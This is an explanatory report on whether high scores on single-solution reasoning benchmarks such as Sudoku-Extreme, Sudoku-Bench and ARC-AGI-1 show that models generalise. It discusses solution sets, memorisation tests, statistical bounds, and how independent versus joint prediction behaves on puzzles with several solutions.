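# Does success on tasks with a unique solution show that a model generalises?

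## Unique answers, solution sets and claims of generalisation

Many tests of machine reasoning use problems with exactly one correct answer, such as Sudoku puzzles, mazes with a single path, and mathematics problems with a numerical answer. A program can mark these answers without human judgement. Researchers often take a high score on problems outside the training data as evidence that a model generalises, meaning that it has learned something that works beyond its training examples. The strength of that evidence depends on which new problems the claim covers and on how much one correct answer per problem shows about how the model solved it.

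Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of hard 9×9 Sudokus, is a good test case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* and counted an output as correct only if it exactly matched the puzzle's one solution. A model trains on 1,000 puzzles and is then tested on 422,786 new ones (*Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement*, 2025). On average, a good conventional solver has to backtrack, or undo a wrong guess, 22 times per puzzle. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reported that a network with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of the new puzzles, or about 370,000. Later models have reached up to 99.90%, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

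Researchers draw quite different conclusions from such results. Jolicoeur-Martineau claims "strong generalization on hard tasks". Wang and colleagues go further and present their model as an advance towards "general-purpose reasoning systems". Yet they ask which algorithm their network runs when it solves a puzzle, and leave a definitive answer outside the scope of their paper.

Both networks are recursive reasoning models, small networks that apply the same update to an internal state many times before they answer. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, has two recurrent modules. The low-level module updates at every step and the high-level module once per cycle of several steps. An output layer computes the answer from the high-level state. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), Jolicoeur-Martineau's simplification of HRM, has a single two-layer network. It keeps a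 current answer y and a working state z. Given a question x, it updates z six times from x, y and z, then updates y from y and z. It runs this loop three times per step and takes 16 steps at test time, each starting from the previous step's y and z.

HRM and TRM train against one stored solution per puzzle and learn when to stop from whether their output matches it, so the unique answer affects training as well as scoring. Both models return one deterministic answer per question, which Jolicoeur-Martineau calls a limitation because many questions have several answers. Newer designs have begun to remove this limitation. For example, the recurrent models in *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) can produce several valid answers to the same puzzle.

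### Instances and their solution sets

An instance is one concrete problem, such as one Sudoku grid with its given digits. The solution set of an instance x, written S(x), contains every answer that satisfies the constraints of x. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) formally defined this set and used it to state the learning problem, which is to find a function f such that f(x) is in S(x) for every input x, with no preference among the members of S(x). A single-solution instance has exactly one answer in its solution set, while a multi-solution instance has two or more, any of which counts as correct.

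The 5-Queens puzzle is small enough to show this by hand. The task is to place five queens on a 5×5 chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Each column must hold one queen, so a list of five row numbers, from column 1 to column 5, describes a complete board. The empty board has 10 solutions, counting mirror images and rotations separately. With a queen at row 1 of column 1, the 2 remaining solutions are 1-3-5-2-4 and 1-4-2-5-3. Adding a second queen at row 3 of column 2 leaves only 1-3-5-2-4.

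The rules of the game stayed the same throughout, and the clues reduced the number of solutions from ten to two to one. Whether a solution is unique therefore depends on the particular puzzle, not on its type. The same is true of Sudoku, where the setter chooses clues that leave only one solution. A grid needs at least 17 given digits to have a unique solution. With 16, as Nandwani and colleagues point out, there are always several, possibly as many as 10,000, and two of them can differ in 61 cells.

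Two common ways to score an answer are with a verifier and by exact match. A verifier is a program that checks an output y against the constraints and accepts any valid answer, meaning any y in S(x). In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a paper on models that learn from automatically checked answers, the verifier for graph colouring checks a complete assignment of colours against the pre-set colours and the edges of the graph. Exact-match scoring accepts y only when it equals y*, the one reference answer stored for that instance.

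When an instance has only one solution and the stored answer is correct, these two tests give the same result for every output. On the empty 5×5 board, they give different results for nine of the ten valid placements, which exact match would reject.

### The answer, the route and the rule

Even when a task has a unique answer, solvers can reach it by different routes (sequences of steps), and models that give it can have learned different rules (mappings from instances to answers).

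Solvers can take different routes to the only completion of the 5×5 board with queens at row 1 of column 1 and row 3 of column 2. One solver works from left to right. In column 3 the two given queens attack every row except 5, so the third queen goes there, and the remaining columns follow. Another starts in column 4, where only row 2 is free, and then fills in the rest. A third tries row 2 in column 5, finds that column 4 now has no free square, and backtracks. A fourth searches a stored list of all ten solutions for the one that fits. All of them return 1-3-5-2-4. Neither a verifier nor exact match can tell them apart, since both check only the finished board.

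Real models can also reach or miss a unique solution in many ways. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) added random noise to TRM's internal state, so that repeated runs on the same puzzle followed different paths. In one example, the noise-free model had failed to solve a puzzle with only one solution. Of 100 noisy runs, 8 reached that solution and 92 stayed stuck.

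The rule is harder to identify because it covers instances that nobody has tested. Suppose a model has learned to solve 5-Queens by taking the step from the first queen's row to the second's and repeating it in every later column, starting again from row 1 after row 5. From rows 1 and 3 it gets 1-3-5-2-4, which is correct. All ten solutions on the 5×5 board follow this pattern, so the trick works on every solvable board that gives the queens in columns 1 and 2. Each of those ten boards has a unique answer, and both the trick and a program that searches properly would score 100% on them.

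On a 6×6 board, the trick and a correct rule give different answers. With queens in rows 2 and 4 of the first two columns, the only solution is 2-4-6-1-3-5, but the trick puts the fourth queen in row 2, where it attacks the first. The trick also fails on a 5×5 board with a single queen, because there is no step to copy. Each unique answer determines what a correct rule must return on that instance, but not what it returns on others.

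### Why test builders want one answer

Single-solution instances are popular mainly because they are easy to score. With one correct answer, scoring takes a single comparison, and nobody can argue that the model found a different but equally good solution. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) explicitly chooses the maze collection Maze-Unique over the more common Maze-Hard because every maze in it has a unique solution path. A model's path is then valid and optimal exactly when it matches the stored solution. The alternative is to write a verifier, which takes care. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns about verifiers that people build backwards from their own solution and that then reject other correct ones.

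*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 100 puzzles: 15 on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 grids and 70 on 9×9 grids. Twenty are ordinary hard Sudokus. Most of the others are variants with extra rules, for instance that the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in its circle. Every puzzle has a single solution, and the paper lists ease of checking among the attractions of the format.

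Uniqueness also makes a stepwise test possible. In one mode, the model commits to at least one digit per turn, and the test stops at the first wrong digit. This works because each empty cell has only one correct value. If a puzzle had several solutions, a digit that differed from the stored grid might still be part of a valid solution.

The best model in the original paper solved 14% of the puzzles in a single response, and no model solved more than 2.9% of the 9×9 puzzles. By March 2026, the top score on the 9×9 puzzles had risen to 25.7%, achieved by GPT-5 High, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

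*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) collects 62,231 logic puzzles of 94 varieties from an online puzzle community. Waugh used a constraint solver to confirm that each puzzle has exactly one solution. A solver can do this by finding one solution, forbidding it, and showing that no other exists. The evaluation set has 300 puzzles from 20 varieties. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27.0% of them in a single response. On a smaller set, where it could make moves one at a time and check the board for broken rules, it solved 56.0%.

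This benchmark does not need unique solutions for scoring, because its puzzle engine checks boards against the rules. Waugh values unique solutions because they make the verdict unambiguous, but notes that only the final board is unique, and that a model may make its moves in any order, and undo them, without affecting the result. Availability is probably another reason to use such puzzles. Hobbyists who compose puzzles generally aim for one solution, so a benchmark that collects their work gets single-solution puzzles without extra effort.

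### What a score may be evidence for

"The model generalises" can mean several different things, and the same benchmark score may turn up in support of any of them.

The most modest claim is that a model generalises to new instances with the same rules, the same size and the same way of choosing the clues. The 87.4% score on Sudoku-Extreme measures this. Swapping the digits of a Sudoku or rearranging its rows in permitted ways gives a puzzle that looks new but is equivalent to the original. Wang and colleagues split their data so that no such transformation turns a training puzzle into a test puzzle. With that precaution, a high score is good evidence that the network has done more than store its 1,000 training grids.

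A claim about larger instances needs a different experiment. The version of TRM that scored 87.4% could not be tested on larger grids, because it contains a layer whose size depends on the number of cells. *Less is More* recommends this layer only for small grids of fixed size. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) uses a network with no parts that depend on board size. It trains the network on 10×10 N-Queens boards and tests it on boards from 12×12 to 16×16, about 750 of each size. Sghaier and colleagues report that ordinary TRM solved 82.4% of 10×10 boards but only 48.1% of 16×16 boards.

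Sudoku-Bench comes close to testing whether a model can handle changed rules, since the model has to read the rules of each variant and work out how they interact. Seely and colleagues describe a puzzle called *Ascension* that combines two constraints, one on arrows and one on cells a knight's move apart. Both are common in the hobby, but combining them here requires a deduction unique to this puzzle. HRM and TRM have no comparable way to take in a new rule, because their input for Sudoku is the grid and they learn the constraints from solved examples.

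This makes it hard to compare the two kinds of model fairly. On five varieties from Pencil Puzzle Bench, the noisy version of TRM solved 91.2% of the puzzles, against 34.7% for the best single language model that answered directly. But TRM had been trained on those five varieties, as Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody outside the companies knows what similar puzzles the language models had seen. The result shows that a tiny specialised network can do very well on the varieties it was trained on, but it is no evidence that the network could handle a new one.

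Finally, a claim may extend to instances with a different number of solutions. In Sudoku, removing a few clues can give a puzzle several solutions without changing the rules or the grid size. A person who understands Sudoku would hardly consider this a new task, especially as more answers are now correct. A test set of single-solution puzzles, however large, doesn't cover this case. Nandwani and colleagues tried the change on a neural Sudoku solver that had been trained and tested only on single-solution puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed.

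## What a run of correct unique answers supports

Suppose a model answers a long series of single-solution instances correctly, and someone concludes that it has a general procedure. A general procedure returns a valid answer throughout a stated domain, including on instances that leave a choice. The conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

1. The model did not guess the answers.
2. It did not retrieve them from its training data.
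3. The test instances represent the population they came from.
4. Only a general procedure would have produced these answers.
5. That population covers the whole domain of the claim.

Ordinary methods can test the first three, and a careful single-solution benchmark may well satisfy all three. The last two are harder to test, because more instances of the same kind may not support them at all.

### Guessing

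A model that picks at random among four options is right one time in four on average. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the rate falls to 1 in 1,000. In a 4×4 Sudoku with 12 blank cells, a model that fills each blank with a random digit from 1 to 4 has a 4^−12 chance of finding the only solution, or about 1 in 17 million, which is the same as its chance of guessing twelve four-option questions correctly in a row.

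These rates assume that the guesser knows nothing. A guesser that knew the rules of Sudoku but ignored the clues would be right once in 288 grids, because only 288 completed 4×4 grids obey the rules. It would still get two grids in a row right only about once in 83,000 attempts.

Luck cannot seriously explain a long run of correct answers when a model has to fill in a whole grid, but multiple-choice tests leave more room for it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a logical formula and four ways of assigning true or false to its parts, only one of which made the formula true. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was always right on formulas nested up to four levels deep with 16 basic statements. At twelve levels it was right 35% of the time, ten percentage points above chance. The models often looked for quick ways to eliminate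 options, which worked only on the smaller problems. A high score on short formulas may therefore come partly from elimination.

### Retrieval

Language models train on large amounts of internet text, where famous puzzles appear with their solutions. In July 2025, Malek and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took 97 well-known logic puzzles and edited each by hand, changing as little as possible, until the answer was obvious.

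One of the puzzles is about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

All ten models did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3, the best model on the easy versions, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human annotators found misplaced material from the original puzzle or its solution in 38 of o1's 97 answers. In 22 of those, o1 gave a wrong answer that almost repeated the original solution.

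The model correctly answered "yes" to the easy chameleon puzzle, but its reasoning was wrong, and scoring only the answer would not have revealed the error. The model went through the original proof of impossibility, found that the contradiction no longer arose, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. But the failure of that proof doesn't show that they could.

To test whether models scored low on the easy versions only because they are bad at this kind of logic, Malek and colleagues took 64 easy versions with numerical or categorical answers and changed the setting and vocabulary but kept the logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. All nine models in this comparison did better on the reworded problems. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The familiar wording must therefore have caused part of the low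 scores. But o3 had scored 73% on the original versions of these 64 puzzles, slightly below its 75% on the easy ones, so retrieval explains much less of its record than of GPT-4o's.

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) reports a similar test of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no such explanation.

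On average, the models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, so the altered versions were not harder for people.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested the models' memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is better evidence of retrieval than a drop in the average score, which could have other causes.

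The result is limited, though, because none of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The same models might do much better with extended reasoning. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal reading on most of the altered riddles.

Other follow-ups used logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reported that performance collapsed on slightly modified versions of classic puzzles. *HardcoreLogic* (Liang et al., 2026) found significant drops on uncommon variants, even for reasoning models with top scores on existing benchmarks. Greater complexity was the main cause, but the models also struggled with small rule changes that did not necessarily make a puzzle harder.

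Models can also do worse on altered problems because the alterations are flawed. GSM-Symbolic, an earlier benchmark, added supposedly irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, and models then did much worse. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores dropped again, but by far less after excluding problems in which the added detail could reasonably affect the answer. Those problems arguably had more than one defensible answer, although the scoring allowed only one.

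Fascendini and colleagues had the same problem. They planned to accept one answer per riddle but found that some riddles had other logically valid answers. Accepting these answers raised the human score on the genuine riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%.

### Learning the test tasks in advance

HRM and TRM learn only from puzzle data, so they cannot have picked up answers from the internet. But their results on ARC-AGI-1 show that "not retrieved" can mean more than one thing. Each task in this benchmark has a few pairs of input and output grids that demonstrate an unstated transformation, which the solver has to apply to a new input. The solver usually has two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell matches the stored output.

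Wang and colleagues reported that HRM solved 41% of the public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested HRM on 100 tasks that are not available online and reported a score of 32% in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It considered the gap on the high side of normal variation and noted that an overfitted model might have dropped to 10% or less. With only 100 tasks, a score of 32% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the gap is weak evidence of overfitting.

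ARC Prize then examined HRM's training data, which contained demonstration pairs from 960 tasks: 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks. The data did not include the test pairs of the evaluation tasks, so the answers had not leaked. But when ARC Prize trained the model on only the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%, so most of the performance came from training on the same tasks used in the test.

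HRM's design makes this training necessary. At test time the model receives only the new input grid and a code that identifies the task, without the task's demonstration pairs. It must already have learned which transformation goes with that code, so it cannot attempt a task whose code was absent from its training data.

TRM also depends on these codes. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced them with a blank or random code, and accuracy fell from 40% to 0%. This drop is expected, because without the right code the input doesn't show which transformation to apply. A person given only the input grid couldn't solve the task either. The experiment confirms that TRM takes its knowledge of each task from training, but it does not show that the model stored the answers.

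HRM and TRM had not seen the answers to the ARC-AGI-1 test, but they had trained on examples of every task in it. Their scores are evidence that a small network can learn a transformation from a few examples and apply it to a new input, but not that the trained network can take on a new task without further training. According to *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), this way of training and testing is standard for such models.

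ARC Prize proposed a stricter experiment, training a separate copy of HRM from scratch on each evaluation task, but had no time to run it. It guessed that the score would be about 21%. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (October 2026), Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck reported this experiment for TRM, with a best score of 19.63%. When they first trained TRM on the 400 public training tasks and then adapted it to each evaluation task separately, the best score was 37.5%, compared with 44.6% in the original TRM paper.

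Learning from other tasks nearly doubled TRM's score, which suggests that such learning can matter more than ARC Prize's experiment with HRM indicated. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, since each comes from a single run and depends heavily on the amount of training. With about a twentieth of the training examples per task, the 19.63% score fell to 1.87%.

The Sudoku-Extreme results do not have this problem, because no test puzzle there is equivalent to a training puzzle.

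### From a sample to a population

Suppose a model passes 300 instances, each drawn independently and at random from the same population. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)^300. This probability falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For n passes without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 passes.

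The bound applies to the population as a whole, and the failure rate on some kinds of task within it may be higher. Pencil Puzzle Bench, for example, has 300 evaluation puzzles, an average of 15 per variety. If those puzzles were a random sample, a perfect score would give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for the whole mixture, but 18% for a single variety with 15 puzzles.

The upper bound also depends on the instances being independent. Suppose the 300 instances are 30 Sudokus, each in ten versions with the digits swapped or the grid rotated, and a model that solves one version always solves the other nine. The 300 passes then provide no more information than 30 would, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%.

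TRM scored 87.4% on the 422,786 test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. If the puzzles are a fair sample of their kind, the margin of error is about 0.1 points. But they are all 9×9 grids with one solution, so testing more of them would only make the estimate for such grids more precise. It would not test the fifth premise, that these grids cover the domain of the claim.

### Two solvers with the same score

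The fourth premise, that only a general procedure would produce the answers, can be false even when the other evidence is perfect, as the 5-Queens trick shows.

Suppose a general solver passes 96% of instances, whether they have one solution or several, while a limited solver passes 96% of single-solution instances but only 25% of multi-solution instances. The general solver is invented, but the limited solver's rates are based on the neural Sudoku solver that Nandwani and colleagues tested, which scored 96% on puzzles with one solution and under 25% on puzzles with several.

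Someone has one of these solvers and wants to know which. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the result with the general solver ÷ probability of the result with the limited solver)

For a single-solution instance, the factor in brackets is 0.96 ÷ 0.96 = 1 if the model passes and 0.04 ÷ 0.04 = 1 if it fails, so neither result changes the odds. Someone who started with odds of 99 to 1 against the general solver would have no reason to change those odds, even after ten million such instances.

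A pass on a multi-solution instance multiplies the odds by 0.96 ÷ 0.25 = 3.84, so ten passes in ten attempts multiply them by 3.84^10, or about 700,000. The same sceptic would then have odds of about 7,000 to 1 in favour of the general solver. The odds would still favour the general solver if one of the ten attempts failed. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.04 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.05, so nine passes and one failure give a factor of about 9,700.

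Single-solution questions can still help distinguish a general solver from a random guesser. If each question has four options, every pass multiplies the odds in favour of the general solver by 3.84, so a short run of passes can rule out guessing. But these questions cannot rule out a solver that works only when there is one solution.

In practice, two procedures will rarely have exactly the same success rate on single-solution instances. Suppose the limited solver passes 95% of them and the general solver passes 96%. A tester could then distinguish the two using single-solution instances alone. But if the solver is the general one, the tester would need about 12,000 of them on average to reach the odds that ten passes on multi-solution instances provide. The tester would also have to know both success rates in advance, to within a fraction of a percentage point.

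Multiplying the ten factors to get 700,000 is also correct only if each solver's results are independent, meaning that passing one puzzle does not change that solver's chance of passing the next. If the ten puzzles are so similar that a solver passes either all of them or none, ten passes shift the odds by a factor of only 3.84, the same as one pass. Ten multi-solution Sudokus that all leave the same two digits interchangeable in the same four cells could come close to this.

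## Forced answers and general procedures

A solver can pass puzzles with one solution and fail puzzles with several, even though the second kind accepts more answers, because its procedure may depend on there being no choice. The procedure may assume that the solution is unique, or its output may be unable to express a choice between linked alternatives. A 4×4 Sudoku can show both cases and is small enough to check by hand.

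### What the clues settle

In a 4×4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. This grid has ten clues and six blank cells:

```
_ _ 3 4
3 4 1 2
_ _ 4 _
4 _ 2 1
```

The last row is missing only a 3, so row 4, column 2 must be 3. The bottom-right box is also missing only a 3, which goes in row 3, column 4. The other four blanks are in columns 1 and 2 of rows 1 and 3, and each must be 1 or 2. Filling in any one of them determines the other three, so the grid has exactly two solutions. In one, row 1 begins 1-2 and row 3 begins 2-1, and in the other these 1s and 2s are swapped.

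A forced value is one that is the same in every solution. In this grid the two 3s are forced and the other four blanks are open. The puzzle site SudokuWiki calls four interchangeable cells like these an unavoidable set, because the puzzle's setter has to leave at least one of them as a clue. Writing a 1 in row 1, column 1 leaves only one solution, so every value is then forced, as in any instance with a single solution.

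In research on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, a variable whose value is forced is called a backbone. *Local Backbones* (De Haan, Kanj and Szeider, 2013) defines it as a variable with the same truth value in every assignment that satisfies the formula. A Sudoku can be written as a SAT formula with one variable for each pair of cell and digit, which makes 64 variables for a 4×4 grid. In the two-solution grid, 56 of these are backbone variables, including those for 3 and 4 in the open cells, where neither digit can go. The other eight record whether each open cell is 1 and whether it is 2.

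Software engineers use backbones to work out what a user's choice implies. *A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems* (Cambelo, Heradio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BusyBox, a set of system tools for small devices. In an extract with six optional features, choosing a static build rules out four of the others and leaves one free. Two of the four are ruled out only indirectly, because they need a third feature that the static build excludes. The user's choice turns open values into forced ones, as the added 1 did in the Sudoku.

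### Forced values can be hard to find

A forced value may still take a lot of work to find. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013) describes a general test that runs a SAT solver twice for each variable, once with the variable set to true and once set to false. If exactly one of the two runs finds a solution, the variable belongs to the backbone. The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of variables, but a single run can take very long.

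Proving that a value is forced is difficult because it means proving that no solution exists without it. De Haan and colleagues note that identifying backbones is coNP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. They also distinguish backbones by how many of the formula's conditions are needed to force them. Some can be found by unit propagation, which uses one condition at a time, with each new value settling the next. Others follow only from many conditions taken together. In their first experiments, small groups of conditions were enough to force a large share of the backbones in structured formulas, but few in random ones.

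Some forced values in Sudoku are easier to find than others, and two rules find the easiest. A naked single is a cell that only one digit fits, and a hidden single is the only place left for a digit in some row, column or box. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, graded the difficulty of 18,000 test puzzles with 17 to 34 clues using a program that repeatedly applies these two rules. The rules alone completed 88.5% of the puzzles. On the others, the program reached a point where neither rule applied, and it had to copy a digit from the stored solution to continue. Every blank in those puzzles has a forced value too, but finding the next one at that point takes a more advanced technique or a search.

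The puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme require heavy backtracking and are mostly of this harder sort. Eppstein (2012) proved in *Solving Single-digit Sudoku Subproblems* that even deductions about the positions of a single digit are NP-hard on grids of arbitrary size.

A program with only the two rules would therefore score 88.5% on Salvatori and Forasassi's test set. On the two-solution 4×4 grid, it would fill in both 3s and stop, because no remaining cell has a forced value. It would make no mistakes but leave the grid incomplete.

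### Three procedures on one grid

This report uses "forced answer" to mean a correct answer reached by a procedure that works reliably only where the constraints leave no choice. The term is not established. Whether a value is forced can be checked against the full list of the puzzle's solutions, but a correct grid is a forced answer only if the solver produced it by such a procedure, which the finished grid does not show.

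A general procedure works throughout its stated domain, including on problems with more than one solution. The domain, such as all 4×4 Sudokus with at least one solution, has to be stated because a program can be fully general for 4×4 grids and useless on 9×9 ones. The procedure may take any amount of time, and it need not find more than one solution or choose fairly between them.

Propagation with search is a general procedure for this domain. It fills in every cell that has only one possible digit, and repeats this until no such cell remains. Then it tries a digit in an open cell and resumes filling in. If some cell runs out of possible digits, it backtracks and tries the next digit. On the two-solution grid, it fills in the two 3s and tries a 1 in row 1, column 1, which determines the remaining cells. It doesn't have to backtrack, because both 1 and 2 lead to a solution there. The procedure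 finds a solution to any solvable 4×4 grid, however many solutions the grid has, and runs out of options only if there are none.

The second procedure predicts each cell independently. It assigns a probability to every digit in each cell, then draws a digit for each cell without regard to the other draws. Even if these probabilities are exactly right for each cell, with the two 3s certain and 1 and 2 equally likely in each of the four open cells, the procedure usually fails. The four draws have 2⁴ = 16 equally likely outcomes, only two of which are solutions, so it succeeds with probability 2/16, or 12.5%. Taking the most probable digit instead of drawing one doesn't help, because 1 and 2 are tied in every open cell. A program that breaks ties by choosing the smaller digit writes four 1s and fails every time.

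The third procedure assumes that the puzzle has one solution and uses this assumption as a clue. SudokuWiki's *Unique Rectangles* explains the technique, which goes back to a forum post of June 2005. The solver looks for four blank cells at the corners of a rectangle that covers two rows, two columns and exactly two boxes. If all four corners held the same two digits, swapping those digits would give a second solution, so a puzzle with a unique solution cannot end that way. If three corners allow only 1 or 2 and the fourth also allows a 3, the solver therefore crosses out 1 and 2 in the fourth.

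The 4×4 grid has such a rectangle before the solver fills in anything. Three of its cells (row 1, column 1; row 1, column 2; and row 3, column 1) allow only 1 or 2. The fourth, row 3, column 2, also allows 3, because its row, column and box do not yet contain one. The solver writes a 3 there. But row 4, column 2 needed a 3, and its column and box now contain one, so it has no possible digit left. Row 3, column 4 also needed a 3, and its row now contains one. The puzzle has two solutions, but the solver can no longer reach either.

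The same move can be correct. If the last clue, in row 4, column 4, is 3 instead of 1, the grid has only this solution:

```
1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2
2 3 4 1
4 1 2 3
```

Row 3, column 2 is indeed 3. The changed clue is outside the rows, columns and boxes that determine which digits can go in the four corners, so the rectangle is the same in both puzzles and the solver makes the same move. Whether the move is right depends on whether the puzzle has one solution, which the solver never checks. SudokuWiki warns that the strategy will not work on puzzles from a source that doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

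This solver would still fail if it did the steps in a different order. If it filled in the two 3s first, it would be left with four cells that each allow 1 or 2, which SudokuWiki treats as a sign that something has gone wrong. *Uniqueness*, a web page on the theory of Sudoku, proves more generally that every use of this kind of argument discards an even number of solutions, because swapping the two digits pairs each discarded solution with another. A single use on a grid with two solutions therefore leaves none.

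A solver that depends on uniqueness can still solve some puzzles that have an odd number of solutions. If row 4, column 4 is blank, the 4×4 grid has three solutions: the two original ones and the one just shown. The technique again puts a 3 in row 3, column 2, which rules out the original two, and the remaining cells lead to the third. Solving one puzzle with multiple solutions is therefore weak evidence of a general procedure.

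The table compares the procedures on four versions of the grid. The third procedure uses naked and hidden singles as well as unique rectangles.

| Version of the grid | Solutions | Propagation with search | Independent prediction | Singles and unique rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 added in row 1, column 1 | 1 | valid | valid | valid |
| Last clue changed to 3 | 1 | valid | valid | valid |
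| Original | 2 | valid | valid in 12.5% of draws | dead end |
| Last clue removed | 3 | valid | valid in 3.7% of draws | valid |

All three solvers are right in the first two rows, for different reasons. Search has only one grid to find. Independent prediction gives each correct digit a probability of 1, so the correct grid as a whole also has a probability of 1. The third solver's assumption happens to be true. In the first row it doesn't need the assumption, because one corner of the rectangle is now a clue and the technique applies only to cells that were blank at the start.

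### Independent and joint prediction in neural networks

Independent prediction matters in practice because many neural solvers predict this way. Nandwani and colleagues noted that in 2020 most leading neural models for such puzzles predicted all parts of the answer at once, "and therefore independently", because this made training and use efficient. The output layer of Salvatori and Forasassi's much newer Sudoku network also scores the nine digits separately for each cell, and the network's training error is an average over the 81 cells.

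The word "independently" applies only to the final step. Before that step, these networks combine information from the whole grid, so the prediction for one cell can depend on every clue. What is missing is a link between the choices themselves. For a puzzle x and a completed grid y with cells y₁, y₂ and so on, the network's probabilities have the form

P(y | x) = p₁(y₁ | x) × p₂(y₂ | x) × … × pₙ(yₙ | x)

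This form can represent one certain answer exactly, by giving the right digit in each cell a probability of 1, but it cannot represent two linked alternatives. If it gives both solutions of the 4×4 grid some probability, then 1 and 2 both have a probability above zero in each of the four open cells. Every combination of them then also has a probability above zero, including wrong ones such as four 1s.

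Ordinary training pushes the network towards such a division if the data contain both solutions. The usual training error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. If row 1, column 1 is 1 in half of the training examples and 2 in the other half, and the network gives 1 the probability p, the average error for that cell is

−½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p)

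This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals one bit. Nandwani and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example, a two-part answer whose solutions are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The error is smallest when the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability in each part, and the network then cannot recover either solution.

The minimum error for the four open Sudoku cells is four bits in total. A predictor that chose the cells jointly could reduce it to one bit, because one 50/50 choice determines all four. Training the independent network for longer cannot close this gap, because the network's output still predicts each cell separately.

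One way to predict the parts jointly is to produce them in sequence, each depending on those before it, as autoregressive models such as typical language models do. Such a model could choose 1 or 2 for the first open cell at even odds and then give the matching digits in the other three cells a probability of 1. Nandwani and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote but leave autoregressive models out of their study. An autoregressive model might still fail on the two-solution grid, because training may not find the right probabilities even if the model can represent them.

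A network that predicts each cell independently can still follow a general procedure. For example, it could always select the solution with the smaller digit in the first open cell and predict that solution with certainty. Its answer would be valid however many solutions the puzzle had. Nandwani and colleagues propose a training method meant to do something similar by concentrating the network's probability on any one of the correct answers. Random noise can also link the cells if it enters before the final step, because all the outputs then depend on the same random draw. Sghaier and colleagues added noise to TRM at this earlier point.

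Training only on puzzles with one solution avoids the conflict between targets, but it doesn't determine how the network will behave on puzzles with several. No training example contains a cell with more than one correct value, so the training error never directly penalises a bad answer for such a cell. The network may still produce one of the solutions, or it may mix two of them. Nandwani and colleagues tested a solver trained this way, and it mostly failed on puzzles with several solutions.

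### Why one solution does not make a problem easy

A classic result in complexity theory suggests that single-solution puzzles are not an easy special case. A SAT formula can have anything from no solutions to exponentially many, and Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, asked whether this variation is what makes SAT hard. They proved that it isn't, because finding the solution of a formula that has exactly one is as hard as SAT in general. This holds under randomised reductions, which are efficient conversions of one problem into another that succeed with a certain probability.

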